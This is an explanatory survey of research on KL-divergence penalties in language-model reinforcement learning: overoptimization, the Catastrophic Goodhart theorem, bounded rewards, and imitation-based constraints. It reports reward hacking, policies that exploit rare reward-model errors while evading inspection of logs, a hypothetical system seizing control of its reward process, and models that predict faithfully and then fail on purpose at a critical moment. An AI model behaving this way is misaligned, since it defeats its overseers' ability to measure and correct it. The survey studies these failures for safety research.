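Overoptimization still occurred in the experiments of Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024), reported in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*. They trained models of 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO and two variants with different loss functions, IPO and SLiC, each with seven values of β. GPT-4 then compared the models' summaries with those in the dataset. As smaller values of β let the policies move further from the starting model, the win rate generally rose and then fell. Runs with loose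 limits often performed best after seeing only a quarter of the data. The curve that Gao and colleagues had fitted to reinforcement learning also fitted these results well, with half the error of a quadratic in KL. The main exception was the largest model trained with IPO, which showed little or no overoptimization.

Rafailov and colleagues measured how much of each policy's departure from the reference the length of its answers could explain. Length explained more of the departure in smaller models and in models with a tighter KL limit. The tighter limit reduced the total departure, but a larger share of what remained tracked length, which is only loosely related to quality.

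These results are less direct evidence about the KL penalty in reinforcement learning, because the DPO loss is computed only on answers in the dataset and so doesn't penalize the policy for new answers it has begun to write. *Mitigating Reward Over-optimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms with Importance Sampling* (2025) suggests that this is why methods trained on a fixed dataset deteriorate more than methods that sample fresh answers. *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It* (2025) describes a separate problem with DPO, which is that it reliably finds the right KL-penalized policy only if the policy network can represent the true reward.

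### Where the penalty beats no penalty

The clearest successes come from image generation. *Flow-GRPO* (2025) trained an image model on three separate tasks, with and without a KL penalty. The penalized runs used a weight tuned to keep the divergence small and nearly constant. Two automatic measures then rated the quality of the images:

| What training rewarded | Task score without KL | Task score with KL | Image quality without KL | Image quality with KL |
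|---|---|---|---|---|
| Showing the requested objects | 0.95 | 0.95 | 4.93 and 2.77 | 5.25 and 4.01 |
| Rendering text correctly | 0.93 | 0.92 | 5.13 and 3.66 | 5.32 and 4.06 |
| A learned model of human preferences | 23.41 | 23.31 | 6.15 and 4.16 | 5.92 and 4.22 |

On the first two tasks, the penalty barely lowered the task score and kept image quality much higher. On the third, image quality was about the same with or without the penalty, but the images lost their variety without it. All of these ratings came from other models, so they are not direct evidence of what people would prefer. Comparing finished runs also can't separate the penalty's effect from the effect of stopping earlier.

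Still, the first two tasks had features that the language-model failures lacked. The reward measured objects or lettering but did not measure how good the image looked. The starting model already produced good-looking images and could learn the task without making them worse, so a penalty on all change protected the quality that the reward left out. When a judge scores overall answer quality, the penalty can't separate what should change from what should be protected, because the policy has to change the same quality that the judge sometimes misjudges. And where the reference model already makes the rewarded mistake, as in the digit task, staying close to it preserves the mistake.

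*What Does RL Post-Training Teach Text-to-Image Models?* (2026) used 553 prompts to compare image models trained with and without the penalty. Their average success rates differed by only 0.006, but the penalty helped on some prompts and hurt on others. Without the penalty, success rates fell more than 10 percentage points below the original model's on ten prompts; with the penalty, this happened on only one. For "a cow and a horse", the original model succeeded in 9 of 32 attempts, the penalized model in 30 and the unpenalized model in 3. On four other prompts, the unpenalized model succeeded at least 25 times in 32 and the penalized model at most 3 times.

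Two further successes came from changing what the penalty compares. Language models assign probabilities to the words of a prompt as well as to their own answers. *Mitigating Reward Hacking via Task Representations* applied a KL penalty only to the prompt, leaving the policy free to change its answers. This kept the rate of reward hacking below 3% on three tasks, compared with up to 100% under standard training. In the talk *A New Definition & Improved Mitigation for Reward Hacking*, Laidlaw reports that a different form of regularization outperformed the usual KL penalty in tests across five environments.

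## Why can the KL penalty fail when the human model's errors are heavy-tailed?

The KL penalty for boosting an answer is roughly the answer's new probability times the logarithm of the boost. A policy that gives a wildly overscored answer once in 10,000 attempts therefore incurs only a small penalty, but its average score still rises a lot if the overscoring is large enough. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that when the proxy reward is heavy-tailed under the reference policy, some policy gets an arbitrarily high average score at an arbitrarily small KL divergence, so raising the penalty weight does not rule such policies out.

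### Heavy and light tails

Kwa and colleagues write the proxy reward as *U = V + X*, where *V* is the true reward and *X* is the human model's error. Let *F̄(t)* be the probability that the error on one of the reference policy's answers exceeds *t*. The error is heavy-tailed if

$$\lim_{t\to\infty} e^{at}\,\bar F(t) = \infty \quad \text{for every } a > 0$$

This means *F̄(t)* eventually stays above every exponential curve *e*^(−*at*), however slowly it falls. An error is light-tailed if its tail falls at least as fast as some exponential curve. Normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed. A tail of *t*⁻³ is heavy. With that tail, the chance of an error above 100 is one in a million, while with an exponential tail of *e*^(−*t*) it is about 4 in 10⁴⁴.

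The scores of texts with a limited length cannot be strictly heavy-tailed, because there are finitely many such texts and so their scores have a maximum. Kwa and colleagues call a reward effectively heavy-tailed if a heavy-tailed distribution describes it well up to large enough values.

### A large gain for almost no KL

The proof explicitly constructs a policy with a small KL penalty. It considers the error alone and assumes that the error has a heavy tail and a finite mean μ under the reference policy. Let *c* be any gain in expected error.

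1. Choose a cutoff *t* larger than *c*, and raise the probability of an error above *t* from *F̄(t)* to *c/t*. Multiply the probabilities of all errors above the cutoff by one common factor, and shrink all those below it by another, so that the total stays at one.

2. Errors above the cutoff average more than *t*, and errors below it average at most μ. The change moves a probability of *c/t − F̄(t)* from the lower group to the upper, so the mean rises by more than (*c/t − F̄(t)*)(*t* − μ). Because the original mean is finite, *t·F̄(t)* shrinks to zero as *t* grows, and the gain is at least *c* in the limit.

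3. Only two scaling factors are involved, so the KL divergence has two terms:

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}} = \frac{c}{t}\log\frac{c/t}{\bar F(t)} + \left(1-\frac{c}{t}\right)\log\frac{1-c/t}{1-\bar F(t)}$$

   The second term goes to zero as *t* grows. The first is at most (*c/t*) log(1/*F̄(t)*).

4. Because the tail is heavy, *F̄(t)* eventually exceeds *e*^(−*at*) for any positive *a*. Then log(1/*F̄(t)*) is less than *at*, and the first term is less than *ac*. Since *a* can be as small as one likes, the KL divergence goes to zero.

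Suppose, for example, that errors are never below 1 and exceed *t* with probability *t*⁻³. Their mean is 1.5, and errors above any cutoff *t* average 1.5*t*. Raising the probability of errors above *t* to 1/*t* therefore increases the expected error by about 1.5. With a cutoff of 100, the probability of a larger error rises from one in a million to one in a hundred. The natural logarithm of that 10,000-fold increase is 9.2, which is multiplied by the new probability of 0.01 to contribute 0.092 nats to the KL divergence. The probabilities of smaller errors fall slightly, which subtracts 0.010 nats and leaves a KL divergence of 0.082 nats.

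The last column of the table gives the cost of the same gain when the tail is exponential, *e*^(−*t*):

| Cutoff | Reference probability of a larger error (*t*⁻³ tail) | Boosted probability | KL cost, *t*⁻³ tail (nats) | KL cost, exponential tail (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10⁻⁶ | 0.01 | 0.082 | 1.42 |
| 10,000 | 10⁻¹² | 0.0001 | 0.0017 | 1.50 |
| 1,000,000 | 10⁻¹⁸ | 0.000001 | 0.00003 | 1.50 |

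Moving the cutoff from 100 to 10,000 makes the required probability a hundred times smaller but only doubles the log-ratio. With an exponential tail, the log-ratio grows in proportion to the cutoff, which cancels the drop in probability. Other changes, such as shifting the whole distribution upward, can gain 1.5 under an exponential tail with a smaller KL divergence, but never less than about 0.58 nats. The KL penalty fails with the *t*⁻³ tail because of the logarithm in KL. The chi-squared divergence would be about 100 for the first cutoff and 10,000 for the second.

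A language model chooses tokens, so Kwa and colleagues still have to show that a policy can produce this distribution of scores. They do this for any setting where the reward depends only on the finished text and each action has a predictable result, as adding a token does. They multiply the probability of every text that scores above the cutoff by the same factor. Texts with equal scores keep their relative probabilities, so the KL divergence between the new and original distributions of texts equals the divergence between the corresponding distributions of scores. The new distribution of texts then determines the probability of each next token.

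### Why light tails set a limit

The earlier derivation of the best KL-penalized policy also explains why light tails block this construction. For any positive β, no policy's penalized reward can exceed β log *Z*, where *Z* is the average of exp(reward/β) under the reference policy. Subtracting the reference policy's average reward μ_r gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mu_r \;\le\; \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) + \beta \log \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\!\left[e^{(r-\mu_r)/\beta}\right]$$

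If the reward is heavy-tailed, the average on the right is infinite for every β, so the inequality gives no limit. *Z* is infinite too, so the formula for the best policy fails and the penalized reward has no maximum. If the reward is light-tailed, the average is finite once β is large enough, so limiting the KL divergence also limits the gain. Kwa and colleagues proved this and also showed that the gain shrinks to zero as the KL divergence does.

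The limit has a simple form when the reward is sub-Gaussian, which means that its exponential averages are no larger than those of a normal distribution with some standard deviation σ. The last term is then at most σ²/(2β), and choosing the best β gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mu_r \le \sigma\sqrt{2\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}$$

With σ = 1, a policy can gain at most 2 points at 2 nats of KL divergence and at most 4 points at 8 nats. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* points out that no training algorithm can beat this bound, since it depends only on the reference policy's rewards. For slightly heavier (sub-gamma) tails, the bound gains a second term proportional to the KL divergence.

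The same bound applies to the true reward. If the true reward is normally distributed under the reference policy, a policy at 0.0017 nats can change its average by no more than 0.06 standard deviations. At that distance, the policy in the table has raised expected error by 1.5, and a more distant cutoff allows a gain of any size. So the proxy reward can grow without limit while the true reward stays where it started. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart, though the name overstates the result, since the true reward only fails to improve.

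Such a policy would also be hard to spot from its answers. With a cutoff of 10,000, it makes an extreme error about once in 10,000 answers and otherwise behaves like the reference policy. Someone who read 1,000 of its answers would have about a 90% chance of finding nothing unusual.

The true reward is safe here only because its own tails are light. If an assistant that manages files can do rare but enormous damage, its losses may also be heavy-tailed. The same construction then applies to the losses, so a small KL divergence puts no limit on the expected harm.

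### Light tails are not enough if errors depend on quality

Kwa and colleagues also proved a favorable result. Suppose the error and the true reward are both light-tailed and are independent under the reference policy. Then lowering β raises the expected true reward, without limit if the true reward has no upper bound. The reason is that exp(*U*/β) equals exp(*V*/β) times exp(*X*/β). With independence, the best policy reweights true rewards exactly as it would if the human model made no errors. (A best policy exists at every β only if the tails are lighter than exponential, as normal tails are.)

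Two further theorems replace the KL penalty with a rule that keeps only answers whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold *t*. Both assume that error and true reward are independent. If the error is heavy-tailed in a slightly stricter sense, and its tail is sufficiently heavier than that of the true reward, the expected true reward falls back to its level before selection as *t* rises. If the error's tail falls faster than every exponential and the true reward is unbounded, the expected true reward grows without limit. An exponential error can give a result between these two. For example, with a standard normal true reward and an error tail of *e*^(−*t*), the expected true reward levels off at one standard deviation above its original mean.

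El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied the same kind of selection and also found that the outcome depends on the tails. They measured the correlation between a measure and the goal among the highest-scoring options. When the error is normal, this correlation falls to zero extremely slowly as selection narrows. When the error follows a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, the correlation can turn negative, so that selecting harder makes things worse. Their rule of thumb for such errors is that, even with an overall correlation of 0.99, selecting more narrowly than the top 14% may be counterproductive.

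The independence assumption is strong, and Kwa and colleagues give a counterexample to one natural way of weakening it. The true reward is standard normal. Answers with a true reward between −1 and 1 receive a normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 2, and all other answers receive no error. The error is light-tailed and has mean zero for every true reward. But a very high score is far more likely to come from a large error on a mediocre answer than from an excellent answer, so the expected true reward stays bounded as the score threshold rises. The paper says this expectation tends to 0. It actually tends to 1, because the best of the noisy answers need the smallest errors to pass the threshold, but the counterexample holds with either limit.

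If the noisy answers are instead those with a true reward between −3 and −1, the limit falls to −1, which is below the average with no selection. The same limits apply to the best KL-penalized policy as β goes to zero. El-Mhamdi and Hoang constructed a more extreme case in which the error has the same mean and variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is thickest where the goal is worst. Optimizing the measure then drives the goal toward minus infinity.

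A reward model's errors could plausibly have this kind of dependence. For instance, invented citations may make an answer worse while causing the model to overrate it. Kwa and colleagues suspect that dependence also explains the overoptimization that Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured, since independent, light-tailed errors should not make true reward decline.

### What measurements of reward models found

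Whether the theorem matters in practice depends on how heavy-tailed the errors of actual reward models are. Kwa and colleagues tested two open models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling 7B-alpha. They could observe only the total score, not the error in it. A light-tailed score suggests a light-tailed error, although heavy tails in the error and the true value could in principle cancel.

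They first scored 30,000 sequences of 1,024 random tokens. The OpenAssistant scores looked approximately normal. Starling's scores had a heavier tail than a normal distribution, but one outlier left it unclear whether they were heavy-tailed. They also used the Hill estimator, which uses the largest observations to estimate how slowly a power-law tail falls, and its results for Starling were consistent with a light tail.

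Random tokens are a poor substitute for samples from a reference policy, so the researchers also had a Llama 2 chat model generate 16,000 sequences of up to 133 tokens. Starling's scores on these were close to normal, and the Hill estimates did not settle at a steady value, whereas for a power law they should. This test is more relevant, but 16,000 samples give little information about events rarer than about one in 10,000, and the construction can use far rarer events.

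To look further out, the researchers ran an automated search for token sequences that Starling scored highly. The best one scored 2.24, compared with an average of −0.33 for Llama's own text, but its log-probability under Llama was about −1,340. A policy that used this sequence 1% of the time and otherwise behaved like Llama would gain only 0.026 points of reward, at a cost of

$$0.01 \times (\log 0.01 + 1340) \approx 13.35 \text{ nats}$$

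That is about 0.002 points per nat, so even a penalty weight of 0.01 would more than cancel the gain from the sequence. A policy that produced only the best one in roughly 630,000 of Llama's answers would have the same KL divergence of 13.35 nats.

The search is inconclusive. Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that it might have missed much higher scores. It also measured the probability of only one sequence, whereas the theorem concerns the combined probability of all sequences scoring above a cutoff, which could be much larger.

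Later work has not found heavy-tailed errors in ordinary use either. In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) write that common open reward models often look approximately light-tailed on familiar prompts. They also report heavier-tailed scores after a policy learned to exploit an open reward model, but the theorem concerns the tail under the reference policy.

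In *Best-of-Tails*, Hsu, Lei and Chen (2026) scored 1,024 responses to each of 500 prompts and found tails ranging from light to heavy. However, they rescaled rewards to lie between 0 and 1, and by a heavy tail they mean that many responses score near the maximum. A bounded reward cannot produce catastrophic Goodhart, so their result does not contradict the findings above. It does suggest that the shape of the score distribution varies a lot between prompts, so a test that pools all prompts could hide an unusual one.

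### Would training find such a policy?

The theorem guarantees that worthless policies with a small KL divergence exist, but training might never reach one. Reinforcement learning can only reinforce answers that the policy samples, so errors moderately far into the tail are a more realistic danger than the most extreme ones. In the *t*⁻³ example with a cutoff of a million, the reference policy produces a usable error once in 10¹⁸ answers, so a billion samples would have about a one-in-a-billion chance of including one. With a cutoff of 100, the same number of samples would include about a thousand usable errors, and the gain would still require a KL divergence of only 0.082 nats.

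Errors of that size should also be visible during training, because a score inflated by more than 100 points will stand out in the logs if ordinary errors are around 1.5. Developers can then inspect the answer. This safeguard is weaker if nobody checks the logs, or if a future system can work out which answers would score highly and produce them without having tried them before.

Kwa and colleagues think that during training with a fixed β, the KL divergence will probably keep growing along with the proxy reward rather than settle at a tiny value. The true reward might then grow as well. They are more worried about training with a KL target, where the policy must divide a limited KL budget between improving its answers and exploiting errors. Once errors are large enough, they argue, the policy gains more proxy reward by making its exploits more extreme than by keeping its answers good. This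 is an informal argument from a toy model, not a theorem.

They did produce the effect by deliberately adding a heavy-tailed error. They trained Pythia 1B, a small language model, using PPO and a controller that aimed for a KL divergence of 0.5. A reward model stood in for the true reward, and the proxy reward was that model's score plus a heavy-tailed bonus based on how often the word "the" appeared. Midway through training, the model wrote reasonable text that used "the" more than usual. Later it filled its answers with the word, and the proxy reward passed a billion. This shows that PPO can find a heavy-tailed error that is this easy to reach by small steps. An error that only appears in one strange sequence of tokens would be much harder to find.

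Zhang and colleagues tested a less artificial reward. They used GRPO to train a 1.5-billion-parameter model on scores from a small reward model, which they made heavy-tailed by raising the size of each score to the 6th, 8th or 10th power while keeping its sign. This leaves the ranking of answers unchanged but spreads the extreme scores further apart. Under a KL penalty, the score from a stronger reward model rose and then collapsed as the policy moved away from the reference. The gap between the two reward models' scores was much smaller when the policy was trained on the original scores.

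The collapse did not occur when Rényi divergences of order 2 to 10, which penalize large probability ratios more heavily, replaced KL. But the penalty weight stayed the same, and a Rényi divergence of order above 1 is never smaller than the KL divergence. The Rényi runs therefore also had a stronger penalty, and some of the benefit may have come simply from staying closer to the reference.

Best-of-*n* sampling is less exposed to this problem because it can make any answer at most *n* times more probable. With a modest *n*, it cannot turn a one-in-a-trillion error into a one-in-10,000 error. For errors with a *t*⁻³ tail, best-of-1,000 raises the expected error from 1.5 to about 13.5, a large but finite increase. Zhang and colleagues proved a general bound of this kind for a broad class of heavy-tailed rewards.

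A bounded proxy gain does not guarantee a better answer, though. Kwa and colleagues simulated best-of-*n* for *n* up to 65,536, with errors independent of the true reward. In all but the most extreme setting, the true reward had twice the standard deviation of the error, so its correlation with the proxy was about 0.89. With normal errors, the true reward kept rising with *n*. In five of the six settings with lognormal or Student-t errors, both heavy-tailed, the true reward began to decline at an *n* between about 100 and 1,000. In the sixth, the most extreme, the errors had infinite variance and selection never noticeably helped.

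### Bounding the reward

The construction fails if scores have a fixed maximum, because making a rare answer more likely still increases the KL divergence but can no longer yield an ever larger gain. For rewards between 0 and 1, Pinsker's inequality limits the gain to √(KL/2), which is at most about 0.03 points at 0.0017 nats.

A cap can also help at larger distances, as in the earlier three-answer example. There, the invented citations scored 5 and the clear answer scored 1, and the best policy at β = 1 gave the invented citations half the time. If the developers cap every score at 1, the best policy at the same β gives the clear answer 52% of the time and the invented citations 1.8%. The human model still overrates the citations, but by less, and their low reference probability now keeps them rare.

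Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, tested bounded rewards on language models. Their method subtracts the score of a reference answer from the score of the policy's answer and passes the difference through the logistic function. The result lies between 0 and 1, and under the Bradley-Terry model it is the probability that a rater would prefer the policy's answer. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass through the data, then had another language model compare its answers with those of the starting model, correcting for length:

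| Reward used in training | Win rate against the starting model |
|---|---|
| Original score | 0.1% |
| Score clipped to within one standard deviation of its running mean | 0.0% |
| Score rescaled by its running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Logistic function of the difference from a reference answer | 70.8% |

Clipping failed when the clipping range followed the running mean, so the ceiling could rise along with the scores. In separate runs, a fixed ceiling reduced reward hacking, and a lower ceiling reduced it more.

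These results support bounding the reward, but they are weak evidence that heavy tails caused the original failure. Fu and colleagues attribute much of the benefit to bounding's effect on PPO's value network, which predicts future reward and becomes unstable when rewards are large. The benefit was smaller with GRPO, which has no such network. Raising the KL weight from 0.01 to 0.1 also improved the win rate, so an ordinary penalty still had some effect in that setting.

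Developers who bound the reward have to bound each score before averaging. Kwa and colleagues consider an objective that instead applies a bounded function to the policy's average reward and then subtracts the KL divergence. Because the individual scores stay heavy-tailed, the policy can push the bounded term close to its maximum with almost no KL divergence. Every near-optimal policy therefore stays close to the reference policy and gains almost no true reward.

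Bounding the reward also hides real differences in value. Kwa and colleagues give the example of an agent that trades stocks. Financial returns are heavy-tailed, and an agent whose reward is capped has no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one. This is probably less of a problem for a reward model trained on comparisons. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a lead of 5 points means that raters prefer the answer 99.3% of the time, and a lead of 10 points means 99.995%. Telling the two apart would take hundreds of comparisons, so the exact size of a very high score usually contains little information from raters.

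## What if the reference policy only imitates the humans we trust?

Developers usually measure KL divergence from a language model that learned to predict human writing, so the reference policy only approximates what people would do. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024) proved that a policy can stay fairly close to an idealized imitator of people and still act in ways those people never would. The result holds for rewards between 0 and 1, so bounding the reward does not prevent such behavior.

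### Close to the imitator, far from the humans

Suppose developers train an assistant's reference policy to imitate answers written by careful staff, then use it as the starting point for reinforcement learning with a KL penalty. The imitation training keeps the KL divergence from the staff to the reference policy small, and the penalty keeps the divergence from the new policy to the reference policy small. The developers want the new policy to stay close to the staff, but these two small divergences don't guarantee that.

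Cohen and colleagues show this with a single yes-or-no choice. Suppose the staff never reveal a customer's password, while the imitator reveals it 0.5% of the time. The divergence from the staff to the imitator is only 0.005 nats, because it averages only over what the staff do. A new policy that copies the imitator exactly has zero divergence from it but infinite divergence from the staff, since it sometimes does something they never do. Reinforcement learning can also amplify the error, because a policy that reveals the password 10% of the time is still only 0.21 nats from the imitator.

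The imitator by itself may be fairly harmless. In *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* (2025), Cohen and Hutter dispute several arguments that an advanced system trained only to imitate humans would threaten human survival. Cohen and colleagues are concerned about a second system that searches the imitator's small errors for ones that earn reward.

### Why an imitator cannot rule out simple behaviour

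The main theorem is about an idealized imitator that uses every computer program that could predict the staff's actions. A program of ℓ bits starts with a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so shorter programs count for more. Whenever a staff member acts, weight shifts toward the programs that gave that action a high probability. The imitator's prediction is the weighted average of the programs' predictions. This method is called Solomonoff induction, and no computer can run it exactly.

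Now take an event that has never happened before and is easy to describe, such as the arrival of the first request of 2027. For every program that predicts the staff, there is an altered version that makes the same predictions until that request and afterwards predicts whatever actions would earn a very high reward. The two versions have made identical predictions so far, so no data from before 2027 can favour one over the other. The altered version has a lower weight only because it is longer, by at most

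$$\Delta = K(E) + K(U) + K(v\,\xi) + d \ \text{ bits}$$

Here *K* is the length of the shortest program that computes something, *E* is the new event and *U* is the reward. The third term specifies how much reward to aim for, where *v* is the target and ξ is the probability the imitator gave to the history so far. The constant *d* covers a search procedure and a few "if" statements. The altered program stays short even if the high-reward actions are elaborate, because it can search for them instead of listing them.

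Together, the altered programs hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the imitator's total weight. The imitator must then give any later sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the reward-seeking policy π\* gives it, which means that

$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi^* \,\|\, \xi) \le \Delta \log 2 \approx 0.69\,\Delta \ \text{ nats}$$

(The paper states a bound about twice as large, but its proof gives this one.) If Δ were 30 bits, the switch would add at most 21 nats of divergence over the whole remaining episode, however long it lasts. The imitator predicts each action from the history so far, so once the policy has acted in the new way for a while, the imitator assigns high probability to more of the same, and further departures add almost no divergence.

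KL divergence over an episode is the divergence up to some moment plus the expected divergence after it. A policy can therefore also copy the imitator, with zero divergence, until something unprecedented happens and then use the entire KL budget.

Cohen and colleagues assume, rather than prove, a setting where high reward is harmful, such as one where a system can get near-maximal reward only by taking control of the process that issues it. In such a setting, a KL budget larger than the theorem's bound leaves the harmful policy available, however well the staff behaved.

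### Why more data helps so slowly

More demonstrations improve the imitator in situations like those demonstrated. But for unprecedented events, the size of the dataset affects the bound mainly through *K(E)*. As the dataset grows, more of the simple events have already happened, and the remaining ones take longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event yet to occur grows more slowly than every computable function that tends to infinity.

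The proof uses events of the form "step number *T* arrives". Some enormous numbers have short descriptions. For example, "ten to the twelfth" is hardly longer than "ten to the sixth". Going from a million demonstrations to a trillion may therefore add only a few bits to the description of the simplest new event, and only a few nats to the budget that developers can safely allow.

The proposition gives no timeframe for that event, and a system that runs for a year will never reach step 10¹⁰⁰. More data could therefore help more within a limited lifetime than the proposition suggests. But a high step count is only one source of novelty. Cohen and colleagues point to self-driving cars, which keep encountering unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

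### The teacher who stopped talking

To look for the effect in practice, Cohen and colleagues trained a policy to play a teacher in a written conversation. The reference policy was the open-weight language model Mixtral-8x7B in its base version, which only predicts text. It also wrote the student's lines. A small classifier scored how positive each student reply sounded, from 0 to 1, and the teacher received that score as reward. Each episode ended at 256 tokens.

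The researchers first tried a fixed penalty per nat of KL divergence. Once the policy found a high-reward strategy, the reward far outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this kept the policy from learning. They then built a network whose total KL divergence over an episode could not exceed a set limit, but which could diverge more at some steps than at others.

With a budget of 20 nats, the teacher learned to say nothing. The student then said nothing either, and the classifier gave each empty reply a neutral 0.5. Empty exchanges are short, so an episode holds many of them. For illustration, eight exchanges of 32 tokens that score 0.9 each total 7.2 points, while 32 empty exchanges of 8 tokens total 16. The policy also removed the blank lines between turns to fit in more replies. A budget of 10 nats was too small for that change or for guaranteed silence, but the policy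 used almost the whole budget moving toward silence and partly succeeded.

GPT-3.5-turbo then compared pairs of transcripts:

| Comparison | Which teacher it judged better | Which it judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Base model and 10-nat policy | Base model, 84.7% | Base model, 71.0% |
| Base model and 20-nat policy | Base model, 88.7% | Base model, 96.0% |
| 10-nat policy and 20-nat policy | 10-nat policy, 82.3% | 10-nat policy, 85.7% |

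A budget of 10 nats can make a behaviour certain if the reference shows it in about one in 22,000 conversations. Cohen and colleagues doubt that real teachers are even that likely to stay silent repeatedly while a student writes things like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the policy was further from the human writers than from Mixtral, as the theory predicts. But this is a guess, because they did not measure how often such silence occurs in the training data.

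The experiment was small, with one base model, one rather crude reward, three runs at 20 nats and four at 10. The researchers discarded one of the 10-nat runs because it earned much less reward than the others, so the results come from policies that optimized the reward successfully.

### Why the total matters more than the average

Most of the KL divergence from the base model came in the first few replies. After that, the base model was also likely to stay silent, so the policy could remain silent while adding little KL. The average KL per token can therefore be low even when the change affects nearly the whole conversation.

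Cohen and colleagues tested this by doubling the episode to 512 tokens while keeping the total budget the same, which halved the average budget per token. The share of empty replies stayed about the same with 10 nats and rose with 20, although the lower average might be expected to make the teacher look more normal.

A per-token limit also becomes looser as tasks get longer. At 0.04 nats per token, the limit allows a total of about 10 nats in a 256-token conversation and 400 in a 10,000-token task. A fixed penalty per nat has a similar problem. If that penalty, β, is 0.1, a switch that adds 20 nats reduces the reward by 2 points. A strategy that gains 0.01 points per step recovers that in 200 steps, and every step after that is a net gain.

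Ordinary training also concentrates its changes in a few places. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, Alibaba, 2026) compares a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained by reinforcement learning on mathematics. The next-token probabilities were almost unchanged at more than 83% of positions in one version and more than 98% in the other. On average, the differences were largest near the start of a response, with a smaller rise at the end. Replacing a small fraction of the base model's tokens with the trained model's choices was enough to recover the gain in accuracy, and the reverse replacement removed it. A policy exploiting a bad reward could likewise change its results substantially by altering only a few tokens.

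### An imitator that asks for help

Cohen and colleagues propose keeping the KL constraint but replacing the reference policy. The replacement comes from *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021), which describes an imitator designed to underestimate how likely each action is.

The imitator keeps a group of the highest-weighted models of the humans. A model belongs to the group if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of itself and all the models ranked above it. The imitator takes each action with the lowest probability that any model in the group assigns to it. Suppose the group has three models, which assign probabilities of 0.6, 0.5 and 0.7 to offering a refund, and 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3 to refusing one. The imitator offers the refund with probability 0.5 and refuses with probability 0.3. With the remaining probability of 0.2, it asks a human to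 decide.

This removes the loophole as long as the true model of the humans is in the group. The altered programs may be in the group too, but the true model gives the forbidden action a probability of zero, so the minimum is zero and any policy that takes the action has an infinite KL divergence from the imitator. More generally, the pessimistic imitator never gives an action a higher probability than the humans do. Dividing by a smaller probability gives a larger log-ratio, so

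$$D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\text{pessimistic imitator}) \ge D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi\,\|\,\text{humans})$$

A policy within 10 nats of the pessimistic imitator is therefore also within 10 nats of the humans. Cohen and colleagues describe the change as replacing "Don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "Don't do anything I mightn't do".

The true model stays in the group forever with probability at least 1 − α/*w*, where *w* is its starting weight. If *w* is one in a million, setting α to one in a hundred million makes that probability at least 99%. But developers have to guess *w*, and the set of models has to contain an exactly correct model of the humans. Cohen, Hutter and Nanda concede that the second requirement is unrealistic in many settings.

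### How often would it ask?

The imitator's requests for help become rarer over time, in the sense that the cubes of the request probabilities have a finite expected sum. In a toy example, the imitator learned to choose restaurants for three clients of a travel agency, considering about half a million possible models of the human agent. Over 32,768 steps, it asked for help an average of 487 times, which was about 4% of the clients' requests. No client left in any of the 20 runs.

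The theorem guarantees much less. Its limit on the sum of cubes grows with 1/α³ and 1/*w*. For the restaurant example, with equal starting weights, the limit is about 10⁵⁰, which would allow the imitator to ask at every step. The good result came from the models being easy to tell apart.

In comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* (michaelcohen, 2021), a forum post about the imitator, the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that some models might predict the human perfectly until one critical moment and then fail on purpose. If a correct model took 100 more bits to specify than an effective treacherous one, and the number of requests grew in proportion to the ratio of their weights, the method would be unworkable, because that ratio would be 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰. Cohen expected the correct model to be shorter, because a treacherous model must both work out the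 right answer and decide when to depart from it. He added that a single request can expose every model that fails at the same moment. Christiano replied that the shortest program for a behaviour may well reach it indirectly, for example by running another program that produces it. Neither could settle the question, which depends on what programs a real learner would find.

### What the repair costs

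No one has a practical way to build the pessimistic imitator for language models. An obvious approximation is to take the minimum over several separately trained networks, but this doesn't correct a mistake that all of them make. Cohen and colleagues are reluctant to endorse it where catastrophe is possible, unless there is a strong argument that the networks cover all the relevant possibilities.

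The repair also limits what a system can achieve. Cohen and colleagues expect it to permit "decently-superhuman performance" but not the best possible. A reader of the LessWrong post *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* objected that people can recognize a good result, such as a cure for malaria, even when no person would take the steps toward it. Under a tight constraint, the policy would have to avoid those steps or ask about them, and the person asked may not know whether they are wise.

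Later methods also abstain when models disagree. *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI* (Kalai, Kalai and Zamir, 2025) combines several existing models, some of which are safe, without knowing which ones. The procedure draws an answer from a random model and is more likely to accept it if the lowest probabilities the models give it are close to the average across all the models. If it accepts nothing after *R* attempts, it returns no answer. The chance of an unsafe answer is at most *R* times the average chance for the safest models. For example, with ten attempts and three models, two of which each fail once in a million answers, the combined system fails at most once in 100,000, however bad the third model is. Computers can run this procedure today, but even harmless language models often give very different probabilities to the same long answer, so the procedure may abstain too often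 to be useful.

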